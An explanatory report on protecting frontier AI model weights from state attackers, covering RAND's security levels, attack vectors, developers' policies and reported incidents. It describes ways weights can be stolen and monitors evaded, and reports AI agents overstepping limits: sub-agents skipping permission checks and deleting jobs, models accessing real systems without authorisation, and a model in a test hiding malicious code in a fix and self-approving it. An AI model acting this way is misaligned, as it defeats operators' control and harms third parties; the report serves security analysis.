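# Can frontier AI developers protect model weights from the strongest states by the late 2020s?

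## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of software that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts text, images or computer code well. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough chips can run the model. The developer's filters, usage limits and logs are on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. A thief can also use further training to undo the refusals built into the weights.

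Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their model weights. As models become more useful for hacking and for work on weapons, foreign intelligence services gain a reason to steal the weights, and protecting them becomes a public concern too. Judging whether the leading developers could keep their weights from the strongest states by 2028 or 2029 requires a way to grade both attackers and defences. The usual one comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attacking operations into five grades and defences into five matching levels. Later writers have largely kept their numbering.

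### Why the weights and not the ideas

RAND (2024) puts the size of the frontier models of the time (the most capable then available) in the terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes. Sending that much data over a network takes long enough that a defender has a chance to notice the transfer or cut the connection.

Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing this file. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and the accumulated improvements in method. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). A thousand tokens make about 750 words, so $1,000 would buy about 150 million words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the chips to run the model and a description of its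 architecture (how the numbers fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Openly published model weights illustrate what a thief could do with stolen ones. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, notes that people can run such models on their own machines without sharing data with the developer, which makes misuse harder to monitor. This privacy helps a hospital with confidential records, but it would also help a thief hide misuse. Developers also cannot recall weights once they are out. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

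RAND chose to focus on the weights both because they are valuable and because a defender has a fair chance of protecting them. Hardly anyone at a developer needs to read the raw file. Researchers and customers need the model's outputs, which a narrow interface can supply without letting anyone copy the weights. An architecture is harder to protect because many engineers have to know it and it is short enough to remember. Training data come largely from public websites and commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them.

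Research ideas are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, found that they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Participants in its workshop thought that some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. The report calls the 2024 grades "weight security levels" and adds a parallel set for ideas. A developer could therefore reach the top level for its weights and still lose ideas that a rival with enough chips and engineers might value as much.

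### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations rather than organisations, because one intelligence service may run cheap operations against a hundred targets and an expensive one against a single target. It calls the scale "operational capacity", or OC. Operations at each grade can do everything that operations at lower grades can.

| Grade | Typical operation | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
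|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools in place, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has few resources but real access |
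| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

OC5 is the grade that matters most for this report. RAND describes an operation by roughly a thousand people skilled in computer intrusion, recruiting human sources and physical operations, with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. They work for years on a single objective with a budget of up to $1 billion. The state backing them can intercept communications infrastructure and give its officers legal cover. Only a handful of operations, those that the most capable states care about most, belong in this grade. OC4 operations are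 much more common, and RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than a hundred a year.

The dollar figures probably make the upper grades of attacker look cheaper to stop than they are. A state that already has a stock of secret software flaws spends little to reuse them, so RAND warns against estimating security from what an attack would cost to develop from scratch. As rough public indications of scale, RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a 2023 statement in which the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

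### Thirty-eight ways in

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts to find out what each grade of operation could do. The experts were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that remain secret.

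The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, steal or guess credentials, break the access control system, or bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as tampering with the software libraries that developers use to build models. Others reach data by unusual routes, such as wiretaps and side channels, which are physical traces like timing, power use or radio emissions that reveal what a computer is doing. The remaining categories are physical intrusion, corruption of suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

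The experts then helped to score each vector for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. A selection:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A large stock of flaws unknown to the vendor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
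| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An amateur scores 1 on 28 of the 38 attack vectors, while an OC5 operation scores 5 on 20 of them and below 3 on only two.

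These scores measure something different from the chance that a given attacker steals a frontier model today. Nevo and colleagues assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the most basic level of protection, SL1, plus whatever particular defence the vector is meant to defeat. They counted progress towards the weights as success, even if the attacker did not obtain them. The scores also reflect attackers' willingness to act, so an armed break-in rates low for OC4 partly because few governments would risk one. Each score covers a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the odds. If a route works one time in five, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 89 percent.

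The expert judgment behind the scores is fairly solid for the lower grades, since the experts' views converged on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. They disagreed about OC4 and OC5, most of all about side channels and large stocks of unknown flaws. The scores are what the report calls a conceptual centre of mass, not a formal average. The report is also not quite consistent about how many attack vectors separate states from everyone else. It gives eight in the main text that are infeasible below OC4 and feasible at OC4 or OC5, and about a dozen in the summary, while the published scores give nine. These problems don't undermine the ordering, but they do suggest treating any single score for the top grade as informed opinion.

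### Five levels of protection

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart OC1 operations, and so on up the scale. The wording is weaker at the top level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state institutions, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations. RAND was evidently reluctant to promise that anyone could build a system that would likely thwart those.

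RAND also published a benchmark for each security level, which lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum. It first assigned measures against each attack vector to the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that vector, so protection against bribery starts at SL3 and protection against planted job candidates at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation. The lists are cumulative, so SL5 includes everything in SL1 to SL4.

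The lower levels look like competent corporate security. SL1 consists of standard commercial products and cloud services, and SL2 of industry best practice applied without gaps. SL3 is the first level to deal with dishonest employees, chiefly by giving fewer people access to the weights and making them work through software that reduces the chance of copying. It also introduces independent security layers and has two of them.

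At SL4 the developer no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights are kept in isolated storage, and a physical device limits how fast data can leave it. Specialised hardware handles every outside connection. While the model runs, the weights stay inside confidential computing, a feature of some chips that keeps data encrypted or sealed off from whoever operates the host machine. Staff may not bring devices near the equipment. The developer holds data for review before it leaves through an interface, and hardware protects the monitoring logs so that an intruder who controls the software cannot erase them.

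SL4 also includes an advanced insider threat programme, occasional integrity tests of employees, and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company. The security team must have experience with intelligence agencies and be able to find previously unknown software flaws itself. It runs automated and manual attempts to steal the company's weights. The number of independent layers rises to four.

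SL5 makes the isolation complete. Except where a model is serving users, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. Everyone who enters is supervised. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as specified. To reduce what side channels reveal, they add noise and delays and make the model take the same time over every answer. Software and hardware come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source, and engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a fault that has stopped a production system. Lost encryption keys cannot be recovered, because attackers could exploit any recovery procedure. Overall protection matches what the American government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and executives and others who handle sensitive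 material get personal protection.

An SL5 developer has eight independent layers. A toy calculation shows why doubling the number of layers helps. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating any one layer, two layers stop the attack 75 percent of the time, four about 94 percent, and eight more than 99 percent. This benefit depends entirely on the layers being independent. Eight layers that share one administrator or one compromised chip may amount to a single layer against an attacker who knows about the shared weakness, and an OC5 operation has years to find it.

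RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It identified the model that serves the public as the hardest part to secure, because customers reach it through the internet. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes addressing this problem with a purpose-built facility that uses one-way data links and formally verified protocols, though the facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

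The experts also disagreed most here. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, which would make much of the SL5 list unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, the SL5 measures would only delay attackers and wear them down somewhat, and nobody could provide the security that the label implies. RAND's benchmark falls somewhere between these views, and no public experiment has shown which is correct.

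RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a standard that a company could adopt clause by clause. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they had input from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers only the measures that take longest to put in place. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the American standards institute's catalogue of security controls, and it reprints each relevant control with the changes SL5 would require. Its architecture has five streams, for network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. The draft adds to the scope of RAND's framework by covering research secrets, inputs and outputs as well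 as weights, and sabotage as well as theft.

### Three things that "reaching SL5" can mean

A company that announces it has reached SL5 could be claiming that it has the listed measures in place, that its defences have withstood a test, or that an actual OC5 operation against it would fail. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false, and each would have to be checked in a different way.

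It is easiest to check whether a company has the measures RAND lists for a level, because an auditor can visit the building, read the access logs and count the layers of security. But RAND presents its list as an estimate of the minimum, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Some entries are also open to interpretation. Two companies could make very different purchases and both satisfy the SL4 item "significant investment in advanced security systems". A company that defines its own security levels can also change what they require. In May 2025, Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had changed the requirements of ASL-3, a level in its own safety policy, shortly before announcing that it had ASL-3 protections. The level kept its name but no longer had to cover employees who try to steal the weights and already have access to systems that process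 them. Anthropic called the change minor, which Greenblatt doubted because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access.

Testing whether a system withstands attack is more informative, at least when the system fails. RAND's benchmarks include red-teaming, in which hired experts attack the system as an enemy would. From SL3 upwards, the team should be elite, well funded and familiar with the system's design and code. But no developer can hire an OC5 attacker. A red team has weeks or months and a budget in the thousands or millions, and it is not allowed to blackmail an engineer, threaten a family or corrupt a chip factory abroad. Failing the test therefore proves that the system is not at SL5, while passing mainly shows that it is better than SL2 or SL3. Tests of single components are more conclusive. A laboratory can measure whether a shielded room leaks radio signals, or whether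 a device caps the flow of data.

Governments and the public want assurance of the remaining claim, that the operation would fail, but it has the least evidence. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can easily go unnoticed. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A developer that has seen no theft therefore has only weak evidence that none has happened.

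Since nobody can observe the outcome directly, it makes sense to state the claim as a probability. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this in December 2024 in the comments on a post on the internet forum LessWrong, *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*. By "state-proof" security he meant that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. By "top-priority" he meant one of the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year. He thought that RAND's SL5 roughly corresponded to this level of security.

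His version specifies a probability of theft and a time period, which RAND's definition does not. The standard is demanding, because if the risk is spread evenly, the developer has to hold the yearly chance of theft to between about 5 and 11 percent against an opponent with a billion dollars. But the risk adds up across developers. Suppose that three developers have models of similar strength, that each faces one such effort, and that the efforts succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one set of weights is stolen within two years is then between 27 and 49 percent, even though every developer has met the definition. A single company's security level therefore doesn't measure the risk that a rival state obtains at least one frontier model.

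A commenter called jbash, who described leaving the formal security world after bitter experience there, rejected the idea that developers could protect weights from the strongest states. At first jbash took "top priority" to mean a priority of the entire Chinese state, on a par with the regime's survival, and replied that no measures would give 80 percent protection against that. After Greenblatt pointed to the OC5 definition, jbash partly conceded the point about the attacker's strength, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use for two years. RAND, jbash argued, had left out many standard spying techniques, and companies would never adopt the isolation and supply chain measures anyway, but would install something weaker and call it equivalent. Jbash thought RAND had already begun to weaken the standard by writing of strictly limiting external connections to a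 "completely isolated" network.

The technical half of this objection is hard to assess because jbash did not list the missing techniques, and RAND's attack vectors do include bribery, extortion, wiretaps and planted employees. But jbash is right to emphasise that the file is *in use*. A running model offers more ways to steal the weights than a file in secure storage, because the weights must be in the memory of many chips and the model must send its answers somewhere. The institutional half is a prediction about companies, and it matters because having the measures is not the same as stopping the attack. If developers substitute weaker versions of the measures one by one, an audit may find every measure in place on a system that falls far short of what RAND's experts intended.

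Greenblatt had the opposite worry. He wrote that even true SL5 might not be enough for long, because once AI speeds up AI research, a state might mount an unprecedented effort, beyond anything in OC5. RAND's scale goes no higher than the operations states have run so far. Whether states would exceed it depends on how much they come to want the weights.

A sensible test of whether developers can reach SL5 by the end of the decade is whether they can stop most attacks by the strongest states, with Greenblatt's figures as a reasonable reading of "most". The evidence will nearly always be about whether developers can implement the listed security measures by some date. That is easier than achieving security itself, though the experts RAND consulted could not agree on how much easier.

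### Hard cases

Suppose a developer has every control on the SL5 list and its weights are still stolen. If SL5 means having those controls, then an SL5 system failed. If SL5 means thwarting "most" operations, then either the system never reached SL5, or it did and this theft was one of the minority of operations that can still succeed. A single theft cannot settle which, but it makes it more likely that the system was deficient. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound system has a 15 percent chance of losing its weights within two years and a deficient one has a 70 percent chance. A discovered theft then multiplies the odds that the system was deficient by almost five, while two years without a theft multiply the odds that it is sound by a little under three. If half of all thefts stay hidden, two years without a *known* theft multiply those odds by only 1.4, so a developer can hardly establish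 that it has reached SL5 by waiting.

Weights are harder to protect against a demand from the developer's own government. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that tries to copy the weights in secret, and it warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. The framework provides little protection against a lawful order, because the developer's management controls the guards, the isolated network and the eight layers, and will open them if it complies. Read literally, a definition based on the world's most capable states would include the home state, so no American company could ever be at SL5. It seems better to define SL5 as protection against foreign states and treat the home government's access as a question of law. The two still overlap in practice. If developers need the national security community's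 help to reach SL5, as RAND expects, officials are likely to be inside the perimeter, vetting staff or accrediting buildings, before any demand arrives.

The framework fits worst when a model steals its own weights. The insiders RAND considers are people, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher, who have real access but far fewer resources and less expertise than a professional group. RAND puts them in OC3 with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A capable model that acted against its developer would have both access and expertise, and it might run as thousands of copies. It would not fit naturally on a single scale where each higher grade of attacker has more of everything.

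Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out, or to sabotage research, as a distinct form of insider threat, and they expect most defences against states to help against this one too. That is plausible for some defences. A physical cap on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending, and so does the rule that only tested and signed code may run next to the weights. Their draft also keeps experiments that models write and run themselves in confined environments, outside the Weight Enclave, the isolated network in one building that holds the weights. But a developer cannot vet a model by interviewing its former colleagues, and the model has to run inside the enclave because its weights are there. It may also have written some of the code that guards it, because Thiergart and colleagues expect models to handle critical security engineering in laboratories that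 are close to fully automating AI research. Version 0.1 of the draft contains no measures specific to a model that works against its developer, which they leave to later revisions.

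## How well the companies protect their weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. If so, neither company has reached the two levels meant to stop states. The other public evidence supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it than readers might assume from a numbered grade.

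The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a dispatch carried by Daily Sabah that it could not independently verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. The grades cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked closely at how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, gave a similar estimate under her own name. She said that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can reach. These changes could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national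 security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that the companies could do "a lot more" and should be required to.

Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic also disputed how the assessments were described, because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither Gupta nor Reuters mentions this objection, so it needs confirming. If RAND did lack that access, its grade is an informed outside estimate that could be wrong in either direction, since RAND might have missed controls that Anthropic keeps secret or weaknesses that only an insider could find.

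"Just below SL3" could also describe very different companies. One might lack a few minor controls, while another might have almost everything except protection against a bribed engineer, and the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker. A company can also have some protections from a level above its grade. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026 that puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, Anthropic already uses binary allowlisting, an SL4 measure under which a machine runs only approved programs. It also limits how fast data can leave, but it does this through its network rather than the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires.

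The report came out in the same week that foreign governments gained a new reason to want these models. On 2 December the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other American officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A state might be able to get those discoveries without the weights, since a mathematical method can leak through a document or a conversation. But if a model helped find one method, a state that stole its weights might be able to use it to find others.

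### What Anthropic promises to stop

Anthropic's own descriptions of its security largely match the outside estimate. When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the security measures as protecting the weights against non-state attackers and said that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". A footnote reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering defines the scope more exactly, excluding sophisticated insiders and most state attackers but including states that use attack methods already known to defenders.

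The company set almost the same limits fifteen months later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of that name, lists the attackers in scope as cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker, exploited one after another) are out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them.

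The exclusion of zero-day chains matters because the ability to use them is one of the main differences between states and criminals. RAND's experts rated attacks that draw on a large stock of unknown flaws as far more likely to work for a state than for a crime syndicate. A defence that works only against known methods would therefore stop a state mostly when the state chose not to use its best tools.

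Leaving out sophisticated insiders may also put Anthropic below SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals. The size of the gap depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated". It is small if the word covers only trained agents placed in the company by a foreign service, because RAND leaves planted candidates to SL4, but large if it covers any engineer who knows the systems well and decides to copy the weights. Greenblatt complained in 2025 that Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3 to exclude some employees who already had access, which suggests the gap is closer to the large one.

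Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that it could not stop these attackers, which makes the admission fairly credible. Its claim that no other developer can stop them is less credible, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems and the claim makes its own weakness look normal.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, and most defend against a recognisable kind of attack. Hardware security keys, authorised devices, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and a ban on privileged operations from unapproved locations make a stolen password less useful. Two people must approve access to the weights, so one dishonest employee cannot gain access alone. Limits on outgoing data and on where cloud files may be stored hinder bulk copying. Allowlisting and network segmentation restrict what an intruder can run or reach, and central monitoring looks for unusual activity.

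Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and did not identify the six. The redactions are defensible, since a public list of weak points would help attackers, but they mean readers cannot tell whether a given control has an undisclosed limitation.

The company expects the job to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are also improving faster than defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026, so a developer that takes a week to install a fix may now be too late. Other safety work also makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs)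 make it harder to get a powerful model's abilities through ordinary access.

### Plans that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, revises the policy Anthropic rewrote in February. The two sets of weight-security measures differ most for the most capable models.

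| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
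| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Ambitious security research projects, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says of the recommendations in the last column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the world may end up less safe, because the least careful companies then set the pace. An appendix contains commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

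This argument applies only partly to weight security. A state that wants a powerful model needs to steal from only one developer, so one company's expensive defences may just lead the state to target a competitor. If those defences also slow the company's research, as Rosen expects, the company gives up progress for a limited public benefit. But the developers' models are not interchangeable. Securing the strongest model forces the state to settle for a weaker one, which helps even if no competitor improves its security. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for whichever company is ahead.

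Even Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations stop at SL4. For models that automate research, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that stolen weights would not help even teams backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that this would require security roughly in line with SL4, although RAND designed SL4 for states' standard operations and SL5 for their top-priority ones. A model that could automate AI research seems a likely target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic's requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so if the most capable states joined such a regime and kept to it, developers would not have to treat them as threats to each other's weights.

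Under its own plan for these models, Anthropic aims higher than SL4 only in research. It promises to fund and complete "moonshot" projects that explore unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but completing them would not necessarily give it a system that stops those attackers. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the roadmap's security section shows a clear gap between Anthropic's current protection and the protection it wants within about a year.

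### OpenAI and the models that stay inside

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires additional safety and security controls during development for models that have reached the "Critical" threshold in one of the capability areas OpenAI tracks, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The requirement covers these models "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". The timing, at least, is right, because a thief can copy a model as soon as training produces a usable version, which may be months before any customer sees it.

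*Closing the AI Security Gap*, which quotes the passage, describes it as an exception among developers' policies but finds the details vague or missing. The passage specifies when OpenAI must add controls, but not which attackers they should stop. Some internal models may also not be covered by the rule. Staff may never test a small experimental variant against the threshold, and a model just short of "Critical" may still be more dangerous than any model on sale.

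Internal models include versions without the usual refusals, which researchers use to measure what a model can do, and versions deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. A developer may also keep its best model for itself. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report describes an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic does not intend to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes that developers start with the internal models that pose more risk than their leading public one, and protect them well enough to stop at least an OC4 operation. A company could then try strict controls on a few models before imposing them on everyone. But researchers use internal models every day, so strict controls on them may disrupt work the most.

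Even a stolen copy of a public model would be more dangerous than the version on sale, because the thief could run it without classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole the Fable 5 weights would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

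In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got some idea of what such a copy can do. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with the normal safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to open-source software and used a second account to approve its own change. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy would choose the targets and could run the model as often as its chips allowed.

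### RAND's standard for SL3

Until August 2026, a company that wanted to show it had reached SL3 had only the loosely worded list of minimum measures in RAND's 2024 benchmark to go by. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching that level, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the American catalogue that the SL5 Task Force also used for its draft. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce in stages over six to twelve months.

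With such a list, an assessor could check a claim like "just below SL3" and report which controls are missing and which attack vectors they leave open. The number of controls in place would not be enough, because a company with 255 of the 262 might be nearly finished, or the missing seven might all concern the same route to the weights.

The schedule is consistent with reports that the leading companies have not quite reached SL3. A developer that began on the day of publication, 25 August, would finish between late February and late August 2027. The Financial Times report came just over three months after publication. Companies that already had many of the controls could have moved faster, and they could have started earlier, since RAND had outlined SL3 two years before. That they may still fall short suggests that the delay is due more to priorities than to missing technology. RAND says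 that the SL3 controls are feasible but makes no comparable claim for SL5.

RAND's six-month forecast looks optimistic for the largest developers, unless they already have most of the listed controls in place. A firm with one computing cluster and a few hundred staff has a much easier task than one that rents chips from several cloud companies and hires thousands of people a year. Some controls also depend on those cloud companies, which a developer can pressure but does not run.

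### Breaches, leaks and thefts

No public account shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The known losses are the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's model weights that RAND cited in 2024. The remaining public reports concern other secrets or people who used a model without permission.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about the company's technology. In March 2026, a badly configured content management system at Anthropic revealed information about its model Mythos Preview before the planned announcement. That same month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake released any weights, but both were the kind of basic error that SL2, RAND's level for industry best practice applied without gaps, is supposed to prevent.

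The more serious case came in April, when outsiders used Mythos Preview itself. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its limited release of the model for securing important software. Anthropic's August report describes contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. Both accounts involve contractors and give the same month and model, but they differ on how the outsiders got access, so they may describe one incident or two.

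According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of the contractors' case from an outside tip. The access route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview could be reached through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It said that nobody had taken weights or customer data, or broken into its core networks.

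A theft of weights would have been much worse than this case, because Anthropic could end the contractors' access by cancelling a key but can't cancel a copied file. The case also suggests that Anthropic responds quickly but may be slow to notice a problem, which is worrying if the problem is someone copying the weights. Limits on outgoing data are meant to give defenders time, but that time helps only if someone notices the transfer.

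Other incidents from the same period also came to light indirectly. In one, an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

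Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment connected the models to the internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Thezvi points out that Anthropic found the incidents only in a large retrospective review, which it began because of events at OpenAI.

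In an even longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for data vendors used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, which could have alerted the company. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The failure did not put the weights at risk, but a company that overlooked a disabled misuse safeguard for eleven months could also overlook a disabled weight-security control.

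These cases overrepresent failures, because a risk report gives more space to them than to attacks that routine monitoring caught. But they show that important failures can go unnoticed until someone outside complains or something breaks, and a thief copying weights would try to avoid causing either.

The public learns of a theft only if the developer detects it and someone then discloses it. Suppose that developers detect half of all thefts and that half of those become public. The public would then know of only a quarter of thefts, and if three had taken place, there would be a 42 percent chance that it knew of none. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) includes the unauthorised exfiltration of weights in its definition of a "Critical Safety Incident". Rules that use such a definition might lead to more disclosure, but they would not reveal thefts that the developer never detects.

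Theft is even harder to detect if the model itself is stealing the weights. Anthropic uses automated monitors that read records of its models' internal work after the fact. One reads all the extended reasoning from the company's most common agent setups, but a monitor reads only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a model took 100 suspicious steps in that traffic, and the monitor sampled each step independently, it would have an 18 percent chance of reading at least one. Anthropic controls access to the weights separately, so a model that evaded these monitors would not automatically get the file. Thezvi was nonetheless unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out.

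### Ways to find out a company's level

Self-reports draw on the most knowledge, because only the developer can see all of its own systems. They are most believable when they are unflattering, as much of Anthropic's August report is. Thezvi had been sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to. But a company chooses what to include and what to redact, and it cannot report weaknesses it has not found. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has the authority to ask for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

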